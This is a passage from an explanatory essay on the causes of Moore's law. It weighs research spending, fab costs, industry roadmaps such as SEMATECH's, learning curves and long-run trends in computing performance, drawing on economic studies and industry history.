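This ratio determines how much more research each doubling requires. Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the industry needs 2^0.19 times as many researchers, or about 14% more, to keep the next doubling on schedule. There were between 21 and 22 doublings from 1971 to 2014, and a 14% increase for each compounds to about 18-fold. The narrowest and broadest industry-wide measures in the table give increases of 10% and 16% instead of 14%.

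The data determine the ratio of β to λ but not the two values separately. Bloom and colleagues usually set λ to 1, which makes β about 0.2. When they set λ to 3/4, research productivity falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which implies a β of about 0.15, and the ratio is still 0.19. The separate values matter for predicting how quickly growth would respond if spending levelled off or AI systems joined the research.

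The ratio of 0.19 for chips is low compared with other fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy, again with λ set to 1. Doubling the economy's productivity would therefore increase the research needed for further growth more than tenfold. Their estimates for corn and soybean yields range from 3.8 to 7.2. Their only estimate lower than the one for chips came from one version of the cotton figures, because research productivity there had risen.

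Research productivity fell faster in chips, at 6.8% a year, than in the whole economy, at about 5%, because chips improved much faster. Transistor counts doubled every two years, while the economy's productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and took more than four decades to double. Each doubling of transistor counts made further progress only slightly harder, but there were many more doublings.

The low ratio fits the technique account as well as the investment account. Transistor engineers had a method that left plenty of room for further improvement after each success, and plant breeders evidently did not. On this reading, research effort determined how fast the industry made the available improvements, and the physics of transistors determined how much extra effort each one took. However, the formula doesn't account for a smallest possible transistor. A β that held from 1971 to 2014 could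 rise sharply as features approach the size of atoms, and the earlier data would not predict the rise.

### Rock's law and the cost of fabs

Chipmakers have to pay for factories, or fabs, as well as research. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, is the observation that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. In April 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, said it planned to spend more than $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each.

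Money spent on fabs works differently from money spent on ideas. Once researchers know how to make a smaller transistor, any number of fabs can adopt the method without using it up. Bloom and colleagues stress this property because it explains how a growing body of research can keep raising living standards for everyone. A fab, by contrast, adds capacity only while it runs, and doubling output takes roughly twice the equipment.

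Transistors got cheaper even as fab costs rose. At the usual pace, transistor density quadruples in four years while the cost of a fab doubles, so each dollar spent on the fab provides capacity for twice as many transistors, even if the new fab processes no more silicon than the old one.

The harder problem is finding enough customers to pay for each fab. At the growth rates that Thompson and Spanuth report, the cost of a leading-edge fab and its process, as a share of the whole market, doubles every nine or ten years. For a while the industry could cope because companies left the leading edge and those that remained could each spread their costs over more sales. This stops working once only one company remains. Demand for AI chips eases the pressure for now, but chipmakers that build fabs to meet it need it to last.

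The research series leaves out most of the capital spent on fabs, so the 18-fold rise in research effort measures only part of what the industry put in. The case for sustained investment also depends on customers being able to pay for both the research and the fabs.

### Did research cause the growth, or did growth pay for research?

Research effort and transistor counts grew together, but that alone doesn't show that the extra research was necessary. Chip companies fund research from sales, and better chips increased sales. If the extra researchers had contributed nothing and transistor counts had kept doubling for some other reason, research budgets would still have risen with revenue. Bloom and colleagues would then have calculated the same 18-fold fall in research productivity, but λ in the formula would be zero and the ratio β/λ would be undefined.

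They explain the large budgets by demand, since computers are useful in almost every industry. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to make research worth paying for even as the research became less productive. If so, growing demand financed the research, but the research was still necessary. They also mention the possibility that, in research generally, established firms have shifted towards defending their market position. Such spending could rise for decades without improving the technology.

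Copper wiring, new gate insulators and FinFETs each took years of paid development, and it is hard to see how the industry could have had them on a 1971 budget. These inventions are better evidence that a flat budget would not have been enough than the growth in spending itself. Profit-seeking companies did pay for 18 times as much research, but competition can force each company to outspend its rivals even when the industry as a whole gains little.

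There is also statistical evidence that λ is above zero, although it comes from the whole economy. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched American firms to their patents from 1977 onwards. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, it tended to obtain about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.8% more by 2016. The comparison follows the same firms over time, so it does not simply reflect big firms having more of both. Fort and colleagues do not claim that it proves cause and effect, since a promising discovery could lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more.

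Causation probably ran in both directions, as in Thompson and Spanuth's cycle of better processors, more buyers and larger budgets. If so, the 0.19 ratio fairly describes what the industry had to spend while the cycle was working. It is a less reliable guide to what an outside funder could achieve by doubling the money in a single year, because the extra researchers would be more likely to duplicate each other's work.

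### What transistor counts leave out

Besides fitting more transistors on chips, engineers have worked on speed, energy use, circuit design and the flow of data to and from memory. If the research series includes spending on that work but the output measure leaves out its benefits, research productivity will seem to fall faster than it did. The patent weighting removes some unrelated spending, which is a good reason to take the 8-fold estimate as seriously as the 18-fold one. But it cannot remove spending on semiconductor research that made transistors faster or more efficient without making them smaller.

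The assumption of steady growth introduces an error in the opposite direction. Tuomi showed that doubling times for Intel's processors lengthened for decades. Bloom and colleagues point out that any slowdown would strengthen their conclusion, because the industry would have been getting less growth from more researchers. If the growth rate had halved while effort rose 18-fold, research productivity would have fallen 36-fold. The true ratio of β to λ would also be higher than 0.19, because the added researchers would not have been enough to keep growth steady.

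Buyers care more about cost than density, and measuring output by cost changes the result considerably. By Mack's figures, the cost of a transistor halved every 3.6 years in the decade before 2015, so transistors per dollar grew about 19% a year with continuous compounding. Dividing the 6.8% annual growth in research effort by 19% gives a ratio of about 0.35. Each halving of cost would then require about 28% more research, roughly twice the increase needed to double density. This comparison is rough because the effort figure covers 43 years and Mack's covers ten. Still, it suggests that the density ratio of 0.19 understates how much research it took to make computing cheaper, at least in the later years.

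### Could the number of researchers have stayed the same?

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues begin their critique by objecting to what the study counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues treat each idea as raising the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues consider the case where each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers, so by that measure research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

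Bloom and colleagues had acknowledged that their unit was a convenient definition, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. In a reply that the critics printed with their essay, the economists say that ideas have no natural unit and that exponential growth is what has raised living standards. The critics fairly object to the title and to how the economists presented the result to the public. But the percentage definition is the useful one for explaining the growth of computing, because the question is what it took to keep performance doubling. Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea does not affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

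Their second objection is that the 18-fold figure is fragile. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could eliminate the rise entirely:

| Adjustment | Basis | Rise in effort that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Count only semiconductor research | Bloom and colleagues' own patent weighting | 8-fold |
| Remove research on solar cells, sensors and other uses of semiconductors | An assumption that these uses doubled | 4-fold |
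| Allow for less talented researchers | An assumption that typical ability slipped from the top 0.25% of people to the top 0.75% | None |
| Allow for older, more bureaucratic firms | An assumption that bureaucracy made progress twice as hard | Effort halves |

Guzey and colleagues consider it implausible that effort stayed flat, and offer the exercise to show how much the estimate depends on things nobody has measured. Bloom and colleagues respond by asking whether anyone really thinks that the same number of equally able researchers worked on Moore's law worldwide in 1975 and in 2005.

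The first two adjustments remove research that had little to do with denser chips, so they lower the estimate of the effort that went into Moore's law. Someone who accepts both would still conclude that effort quadrupled, and that each doubling of density required about 7% more research. The last two are possible reasons why a given amount of money achieved less. If the best engineers moved to software companies, or if managers slowed down good ideas, the chip industry still had to spend more to keep its pace. Both explanations are consistent with the investment account. They would change the forecast, though, because an industry might be able to fix poor management or attract talented people back, but it cannot remove the physical limit set by the size of atoms.

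The talent adjustment is by far the largest, and it rests on thin evidence that includes no measure of the ability of chip engineers in 1971 or 2014. The critics draw on studies that followed mathematically gifted young people, in which those in the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those just inside the top 1%. They reduce this to a fourfold difference because their example involves a smaller drop in talent.

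Dividing research spending by wages corrects for talent only if firms pay people in proportion to what they contribute. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 22% more than the average male graduate, who earned about $20,500. Few people would say he contributed only 22% more. If the chip industry once had many such people and paid them ordinary salaries, this method understates its early research effort.

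### Less able researchers, or ideas that are harder to use

The economists Ekerdt and Wu (2024) later gave a better estimate of how much talent has declined. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, they argue that the expansion of research itself lowered the average ability of researchers. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, mostly because many more people go to college. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers would tend to be less able.

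Ability cannot be observed directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving are less able than the typical researcher. People who moved into research had earned more than the graduates they left behind, which suggests that graduates close to entering research are abler than the typical graduate outside it. Earnings among graduates also became more spread out as colleges expanded, as one would expect if the new graduates were more mixed in ability. Using these facts in a model of how people choose education and work, they estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

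Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents in a July 2026 supplement. They compare inventors by the decade of their first patent, counting only patents granted in the first ten years of a career and citations received within ten years. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap was about 30% for inventors who started in the 2000s and 13% for the 1990s group. Ekerdt and Wu warn that a lack of experience could explain part of this, especially if each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. In that case, the later inventors may have been just as able but faced a harder task.

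A fall of 49% means that researchers became about half as able on average. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the whole US economy fell eightfold, or by three halvings, between the 1960s and the 2000s. Declining ability would account for about one of those halvings. If the ability of researchers at chip companies fell by the same amount, Guzey and colleagues' third adjustment would show a doubling of effort rather than no rise. Even this smaller adjustment may be too large, since dividing by wages already removes part of any decline in talent.

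The decline in researchers' average ability would also be temporary, ending when the share of people working in research stops rising, whereas a technology that gets harder to improve stays hard. After separating the two effects, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run income growth 1.85 times as high as the same models would otherwise give. If their argument applies to chips, part of the 14% rise in research per doubling came from rapid hiring, and an industry growing more slowly would need a smaller increase for each doubling.

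Fort and colleagues raise a different doubt about Bloom and colleagues' measure of growth per researcher, which combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Either step could have become harder, so Fort and colleagues measured them separately, using patents to count ideas. Across all American firms, they found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose from 1977 onwards. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. However, the growth that firms achieved apart from their own patents and hiring fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues conclude that growth is getting harder to find, rather than ideas.

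Fort and colleagues found that two measures of patent quality also rose per dollar of research, which suggests that firms were not simply filing more patents on lesser ideas. The measures were citations from other firms and the number of breakthroughs, which are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. If patents had become trivial, their link with growth should also have weakened. However, firms keep some inventions secret, and those could have become harder to find without affecting any of these figures.

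It is unclear how far this applies to chips. Manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% over the period, while software and service firms became much more important, so an average for the whole economy is weak evidence about chipmakers. Among publicly traded companies, the source of Bloom and colleagues' chip data, ordinary patents per research dollar fell, although citations and breakthroughs rose. The explanations Fort and colleagues suggest for weak growth, such as changes in regulation or competition, also do not directly concern the number of transistors that fit on a chip.

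Their distinction is still useful for chips in another form. Engineers may have kept finding ideas as easily as before but needed more of them for each doubling. The series of separate inventions that chipmakers needed once Dennard's recipe was no longer enough suggests this. Bloom and colleagues' figures would look the same if each idea had instead become harder to find, and the industry's research spending would have risen in either case.

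## The case for a shared target: the industry roadmap

Rising research budgets explain how chipmakers could afford each new generation of chips, but not why hundreds of separate companies had their parts of it ready at about the same time. One explanation is that the companies used Moore's law as a shared schedule. Once enough of them expected transistor counts to double on time, each could plan its spending accordingly, and their combined spending helped make the expectation come true. This is a variant of the investment account, about how companies timed and directed their money rather than how much they spent.

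### Why companies needed a common date

A new process node needs finer lithography machines, new light-sensitive coatings, purer materials, better inspection tools and new design software. Different companies supply most of these, and each depends on the others. A supplier earns little from a machine that prints finer lines if no coating can hold the pattern. A supplier that finishes two years early has its money tied up in a product nobody can use, and one that finishes late delays the others.

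Suppose a node depends on ten suppliers, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready on time. All ten will be ready only 35% of the time. If a published schedule raises each supplier's chance to 98%, all ten will be ready 82% of the time. A schedule can do this because suppliers can use it to see what the others are working towards and to spot early which part is falling behind.

The dependence extends to the people who buy computers. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) points out that people bought computers to run software, so Intel needed software companies to write programs for its newest processors. Those programs often ran badly on older machines, which gave customers a reason to upgrade and Intel the sales to pay for its next fab.

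Chip designers needed better software too. Early designers drew circuits by hand, so a chip with twice as many transistors took about twice as many engineers. The same post estimates that without automated design tools, chips would have stopped at around 150,000 transistors in the early 1980s. It gives no calculation for that number, but the general point is sound. Smaller transistors would still have made chips cheaper, but nobody could have designed the much larger circuits they allowed.

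### A prophecy that helps to fulfil itself

The sociologist MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, argues that a steady pattern of technical change lasts partly because engineers and investors believe it will. His best evidence comes from the supercomputer business, where people broadly agreed from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. Designers used these estimates to judge what their competitors would be selling by the time a new machine was ready.

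The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect a roughly fourfold gain from faster components, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. He based the goal on the expected rate of progress, then chose a combination of methods to reach it.

The expectation also held designers back. A machine much faster than the trend would have cost more and carried a greater risk of failure, and managers had little reason to pay for more speed than they needed to compete. If MacKenzie is right, a shared target makes progress steadier but not always faster.

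MacKenzie applies the same reasoning to Moore's law, but with less evidence, because he said he knew of almost no published research on what caused the pattern. He also accepted that expecting a trend to continue does not always sustain it. In the 1960s, many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades, but their speeds stopped rising.

### How Japanese competition fixed the pace

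Few companies were planning around Moore's forecast when he revised it in 1975. That changed when Japanese companies entered the market for DRAM, the chips used as a computer's main memory. Each generation of DRAM held four times as much data as the one before. In his Scientific American interview, Moore said that the industry had previously seemed to move in more or less random directions. Once Japanese companies understood this pattern in DRAM, they knew where the industry was going and became formidable competitors.

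American firms fell behind in the 64-kilobit generation, around 1980, when they tried ambitious designs that would also prepare them for the 256-kilobit chip and ran into delays. Japanese firms, which had just finished a joint research programme with government support, improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead. They reached the market almost two years earlier, and by 1983 they held about three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

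In earlier years, similar trouble at most of the American firms would probably have delayed the whole generation of chips. With capable rivals abroad, a firm that fell behind lost its customers. Trying to get ahead of schedule was also risky, because the attempt could make a firm late. Competition therefore gave firms reason to keep to the expected pace, and DRAM density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

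### SEMATECH and the roadmaps

The American response turned an informal expectation into a written plan. In 1987 an advisory board to the Defense Department warned that the decline of American chipmakers threatened national security. The government agreed to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH increasingly worked on the equipment and materials that chipmakers bought from suppliers. The consortium admitted only American companies at first, and turned away the Japanese firm NEC in 1988.

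SEMATECH and its partners used technology roadmaps to plan. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia 1997) defines a roadmap as the result of joint planning that identifies an industry's performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for meeting them, and a common path for research. Competing companies cannot normally agree on when to introduce new technology, but a law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust suits.

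*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) records who wrote the early versions. About 20 planners from SEMATECH's future member companies led the first workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 a federal advisory committee brought together nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government for a more ambitious plan, MicroTech 2000. The industry's trade association then took over the work and asked Moore to lead it. In November 1992 about 200 people met in Texas for three days and split into 11 working groups to set out what the industry would need for the next fifteen years.

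The 1992 roadmap gave dates for feature sizes, memory capacity, chip size and wafer diameter. It also set a target for the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon, which was to fall from $4.00 in 1992 to $3.50 in 2007. It divided that cost among the processing steps, with 35% going to lithography. A lithography company could work out that its step should cost about $1.33 per square centimetre in 1998, when the total was to be $3.80. The company therefore knew when customers would want its machine and roughly what they could afford.

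The 1992 groups' work led directly to at least one spending decision. They concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with fab technology, and SEMATECH's board ordered work on those areas the next year.

The roadmap's overall pace came from Moore's law, not from a calculation of what was best for the industry. When nearly 300 people met to update the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that the industry could keep quadrupling chip complexity every three years. But they could not agree on how to forecast a slowdown, according to Spencer and Seidel, so the organizers kept Moore's law as their starting assumption.

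The 1997 edition was the last national one. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly sponsored its international successor. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2012) is one of the later updates. The final edition appeared in 2016, and a broader roadmap covering devices and whole systems replaced it.

### From three years to two

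The most useful test of the shared-target view is the 1990s, when the time between process nodes fell from about three years to two. Each node shrank features by a factor of about 1.4, which doubled density, so the shorter interval raised density growth from 26% a year to 41%.

Transistor counts doubled every two years or faster, even though new nodes came three years apart, because shrinking was only part of the growth. In the 1992 roadmap, the step from 16-megabit to 64-megabit DRAM quadrupled chip capacity in three years. Finer features accounted for a factor of about 2, a larger chip for about 1.5, and better use of the space for the remaining 1.3.

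Minutes of a talk by William Spencer, who took charge of SEMATECH in the early 1990s, list when the industry reached each feature size (Spencer 2002, in *Semiconductors*). The table compares these dates with those in the two plans.

| Feature size | MicroTech 2000 plan (1991) | 1992 roadmap | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |

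Under Spencer, SEMATECH had explicitly set out to cut the interval from three years to two. Flamm concludes that the roadmaps appear to have changed the pace of innovation, because they let companies find likely obstacles early and concentrate research on them. He has a stake in the question, since he was one of the American officials who devised the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. But he also acknowledges that stronger global competition gave companies a reason to move faster.

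Other accounts put more weight on competition. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the whole shift to competition. A speaker at a National Academies meeting said the roadmap committee changed the interval partly because of what the technology allowed and partly because of competitive pressure. Spencer himself found the reason hard to identify, saying only that a group of companies seemed to have discussed a two-year cycle and decided it was possible and therefore desirable.

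The technology allowed a two-year schedule. The finest line that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light, its optics, and a constant that engineers find by experiment. Spencer reported that engineers had improved this constant by a factor of two since 1995, which let them print finer lines with the same light. Halving the line width advances the process by two nodes. Without that unexpected room for improvement, the suppliers might have missed the schedule however firmly they had agreed to it.

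The order of events also weakens the case for the published roadmap, because its target did not cause the first acceleration. The 1994 edition still called for three-year intervals between nodes, and the industry moved faster. The roadmap adopted two-year intervals for later nodes only in 1997, after the 250-nanometre node had arrived a year early. SEMATECH's own strategy may still have contributed to the acceleration.

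Later roadmaps predicted a return to the three-year cycle, and some in the industry wanted one because two-year nodes were hurting profits. Companies kept to two years anyway. Flamm explains that a company gains no advantage by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, and may lose heavily if they do not. The industry may have found it easier to speed up together than to slow down together because a shared schedule can assure companies that their suppliers will be ready, but not that their rivals will wait.

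Chip prices fell much faster after 1995. Adjusted for quality, microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. The annual decline for DRAM rose from 8% to 53%. But a glut caused part of the later fall in DRAM prices, because manufacturers built too much capacity after flat prices and high profits in the early 1990s. Flamm mentions that shrinking profit margins may also have lowered microprocessor prices.

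Flamm estimates that cheaper manufacturing accounted for about half of the fall in microprocessors' quality-adjusted prices, and that the shorter cycle accounted for between one-sixth and one-third of that half, or 8% to 17% of the total fall. He considers this too low because it leaves out the gains in chip speed from smaller transistors. Even so, the shorter cycle explains only a minority of the improvement that buyers saw, and the roadmap was only partly responsible for the shorter cycle.

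### Targets that failed

Around 2000, Intel forecast processors running at 10 gigahertz, but its top desktop chip of 2021 reached only 5.2. The obstacle was heat, which setting a schedule could not remove. Intel had both the money and the motive to reach the target, since it led the market and customers treated clock speed as a measure of quality.

Chipmakers kept introducing new process nodes while clock speeds stalled. Contract chipmakers began mass production at 90 nanometres in late 2004 and at 65 nanometres two years later. With the same budgets and habit of planning around targets, the industry met its target for transistor size but missed its target for transistor speed, because engineers had a workable method only for making transistors smaller.

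An industry can still meet a target when a particular method fails, if another is available. In 1987 SEMATECH's planners listed X-ray lithography as an option for printing 350-nanometre features. They did not plan to extend the existing mercury-lamp technology to that size, and the industry decided to do so only in 1994. It still reached the 350-nanometre node in 1995.

EUV was harder to replace. Its developers had hoped to have it ready as early as 2004, but in 2015 Mack reported in IEEE Spectrum that chipmakers were still waiting. They kept shrinking transistors by splitting the finest patterns into two exposures, which took twice as long and raised costs. The delay shows that a published date is weak evidence that a technology will be ready by then. A missed date does not prove that a method will fail, however, since EUV did eventually work.

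A shared schedule can therefore help companies spend on the right problems at the right time, and so achieve technically possible improvements sooner, but it doesn't make more improvements possible. Progress also doesn't seem to depend on a public roadmap. By the time the international roadmap ended, only a handful of companies made leading-edge chips, and they could agree on dates with their suppliers privately. Mass production at nodes named 10, 7 and 5 nanometres followed between 2017 and 2020, though this is only a rough sign of continued progress, since a schedule of names is easier to keep than one of measured dimensions.

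### Nvidia's yearly schedule

The most closely watched target in AI hardware now comes from one company, Nvidia. In 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would release new AI chips every year instead of about every two, and announced a generation called Rubin for 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin, the system built around those chips, began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia therefore met the date it had set two years earlier.

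Like the old roadmaps, Nvidia's schedule lets memory makers, packaging firms and data-centre builders know when to have their own products ready. But Nvidia decides what counts as a new generation, so it can keep the schedule even in a year when the improvement is small. Yearly releases can be credited with speeding up progress only if the performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips improves faster than the 49% a year that Epoch AI estimates for AI chips in general.

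## The case for production experience or for time alone

Chip companies planned around Moore's law because they expected the trend to continue, but it might have continued without those plans. Two other explanations are based only on the shape of the curves. One explains the growth by production experience, and the other by the passage of time alone.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft manufacturing in which the cost of building a plane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general form of Wright's law is

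*C* = *C*₁ × *Z*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the cost of a unit, *C*₁ the cost of the first one, *Z* the number made so far, and *b* a constant for each product. Doubling *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). Wright's 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

According to Rhines's *Moore's Law is Unconstitutional!* (2019), Texas Instruments used the law to set prices in the 1960s. Suppose a part costs $10 to make once the company has produced 1,000 of them, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 takes 6.6 doublings, so the cost should fall to about $2.27. A company confident of this could charge $3 from the start. It would lose money on every part until it had made about 42,000, but the low price would win customers and help it reach that volume sooner.

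Transistor costs fell faster than aircraft costs. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate an experience exponent (*b*) of 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM, so costs fell by 44% and 38%, respectively, with each doubling of cumulative production.

### One line from vacuum tubes to silicon

Rhines, who ran the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, applies the law to the whole history of electronic computing. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, he argues that the cost of a switch has fallen by a fixed percentage each time the total number made has doubled, and that vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits all lie on one line. If he is right, computing can keep getting cheaper after transistors stop shrinking, because engineers will find another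 way to cut the cost of a switch.

Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) also proposed restating Moore's law as a learning curve. Van Gerven (2023), in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, points out that this idea conflicts sharply with the shared-target view. Under Rhines's theory, Soviet engineers cut off from the West would also have reduced costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace.

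Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, supports Rhines's argument. Its makers have lowered the cost of a bit by stacking 32 or more layers of cells on one chip, without having to rely on smaller cells. But memory also distorts his chart, because he counts a memory bit and a logic gate as equivalent switches, and memory's share of those switches rose from 50% to 99.6% over about twenty years. He reports on the industry website SemiWiki that revenue per transistor was falling by 32% a year in 2019, and acknowledges that the price of transistors in processors was falling more slowly. The line for all switches can therefore stay straight while progress in processors slows.

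A chart that covers such a wide range also makes slowdowns hard to see. If the cost of a switch fell by 16% a year for five years instead of 32%, it would be nearly three times as high as expected. On a vertical axis covering ten orders of magnitude, that gap would take up less than 5% of the height.

Rhines regards the learning curve as a law of nature. He expects prices that rise above the line to spend a similar period below it, and cites the memory shortages of 2016 to 2018 as a time when prices rose above it. Lafond and colleagues found little support for such a correction. For about half of their 51 products, a standard check indicated that a straight-line relationship between costs and cumulative production might be spurious. They preferred a model in which each year's surprise has a lasting effect, so a bad year leaves later costs higher than they would have been.

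Rhines's own evidence on the cost of testing chips is another difficulty for the argument from experience. Until 2001, the cost of testing each transistor fell more slowly than the cost of making it. Engineers then introduced test-data compression, which cut the data needed tenfold at first and nearly a thousandfold by 2018. Rhines considers such an invention inevitable, but testing companies had been gaining experience for decades, and improvement sped up only with this technique.

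Practice clearly helps within one generation of chips, because engineers trace the causes of defects and raise the yield. If a fab's yield rises from 20% to 80%, each working chip costs a quarter as much. After that, better yield can add at most 25% more working chips. A 300-million-fold fall in the price of a transistor needed new generations of chips, so experience could explain it only if experience with one generation helped with the next. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, a paper by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), cites a study by the economists Irwin and Klenow that found this benefit for only two of seven types of DRAM. The same study found that chipmakers learned a great deal from the experience of other companies, including companies abroad.

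Rhines also uses the learning curve to explain why Moore revised his forecast. He thinks the doubling time went from one year to two, and then to 18 months, because growth in the number of transistors sold slowed and later recovered. But Moore denied giving the 18-month figure, and he forecast the change to two years because he expected gains from clever design to run out.

### Kurzweil's paradigms and the long record

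The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil looked further back than Moore or Rhines. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for machines built throughout the twentieth century. He grouped them into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, computers built from separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law described only the fifth. He argued that when one technology approached its limits, the pressure to find another grew, and the new one continued the trend.

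By Kurzweil's figures, growth in computing performance per dollar sped up over time, from doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 to every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Tuomi objected that the history of computing does not support a law of this kind, and his data show the doubling time for Intel's processors lengthening. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that uneven doubling is still exponential growth, and that performance per dollar matters more than transistor counts. Tuomi's objection still applies to forecasts that extend the trend by date, because they need a stable doubling time.

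The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), beginning with calculation by hand. He found that performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Progress was slow until a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, and almost all of the improvement came after it. Kurzweil's average for 1910 to 1950 can hide this break, because the period ends after the first electronic computers appeared.

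The growth rate of computing performance changed abruptly in the 1940s, which is evidence against the view that time alone drives growth. Engineers at that time replaced moving parts with electronic switches, and governments began paying for computers for military use. Because both happened at the same time, the change does not show whether technique or investment was responsible.

Later progress was not steady either. The growth rates below come from index figures for performance per unit cost in *Technologies for Processors and Memory*, a University of North Dakota teaching page.

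| Period | Change in technology | Total gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1965 | Vacuum tubes to transistors | 35-fold | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors to integrated circuits | 26-fold | 38% | 2.1 years |
| 1975–1995 | Early integrated circuits to very-large-scale ones | 2,700-fold | 48% | 1.8 years |
| 1995–2020 | Very-large-scale circuits to still denser ones | 210,000-fold | 63% | 1.4 years |

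Taken at face value, the figures support Kurzweil's claim that growth accelerated. But the last row is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the 8% annual growth that Thompson and Spanuth found for universal processors from 2008 to 2013, and because the teaching page does not explain how performance was measured.

### Why some technologies improve faster than others

Technologies other than computing also improve exponentially. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports that Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues measured progress in 30 technologies and found rates from 3.1% to 65% a year. Each technology's rate stayed roughly constant. At 3% a year, performance doubles in about 23 years, and at 65% in less than a year and a half. Time passes equally fast for all of them, so the differences must come from something about each technology.

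Magee's group found that performance kept growing exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not. Patent counts usually rise with research spending, so this is the best evidence for the view that performance improves with time alone. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) conclude in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that the trend is independent of research effort.

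Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a field can improve by using ideas from research funded in other fields. Lithography used lasers, and chip designers used software. A count of one field's patents misses those contributions. Singh and colleagues' own method is consistent with this. They estimated rates of improvement for 1,757 technologies, from 1.9% a year for skin treatments such as hair removal to 228.8% for some network software, and the number of patents in a field was a poor predictor of its rate. The best predictor was how central a field's patents were in the network of citations between all patents. But these rates are predictions from patents, and few are backed by measurements of performance.

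Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation for the exponential growth and the different rates. They assume that inventors combine existing ideas, often by analogy. When the Wright brothers worked out how to control an aeroplane, for example, they drew on cycling, the wing tips of birds and a twisted cardboard box. Each new idea can combine with existing ones, so a larger stock of ideas produces more new ones, and the stock grows exponentially. Unless science kept adding basic ideas, the useful combinations would run out.

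All fields draw on this stock, but they benefit from it at different rates for two reasons:

- **Interactions between parts.** An improvement to one component is easier to use if the others can stay as they are. Machines that carry power are difficult in this respect. A transmitter and receiver have to match electrically for power to pass efficiently, so engineers often cannot change one without changing the other. Parts of a chip that handle information are easier to redesign separately.
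- **Scaling.** In many technologies, performance varies as a power of some dimension of the design. The higher that power, the more engineers gain from a given change in size.

Blast furnaces and chips show how much scaling can matter. According to a 1974 study that Basnet and Magee cite, doubling the size of a blast furnace reduces its costs by about 40%, so a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much. Under Dennard scaling, halving every dimension of a transistor gave eight times as many switching operations per second from the same area and power.

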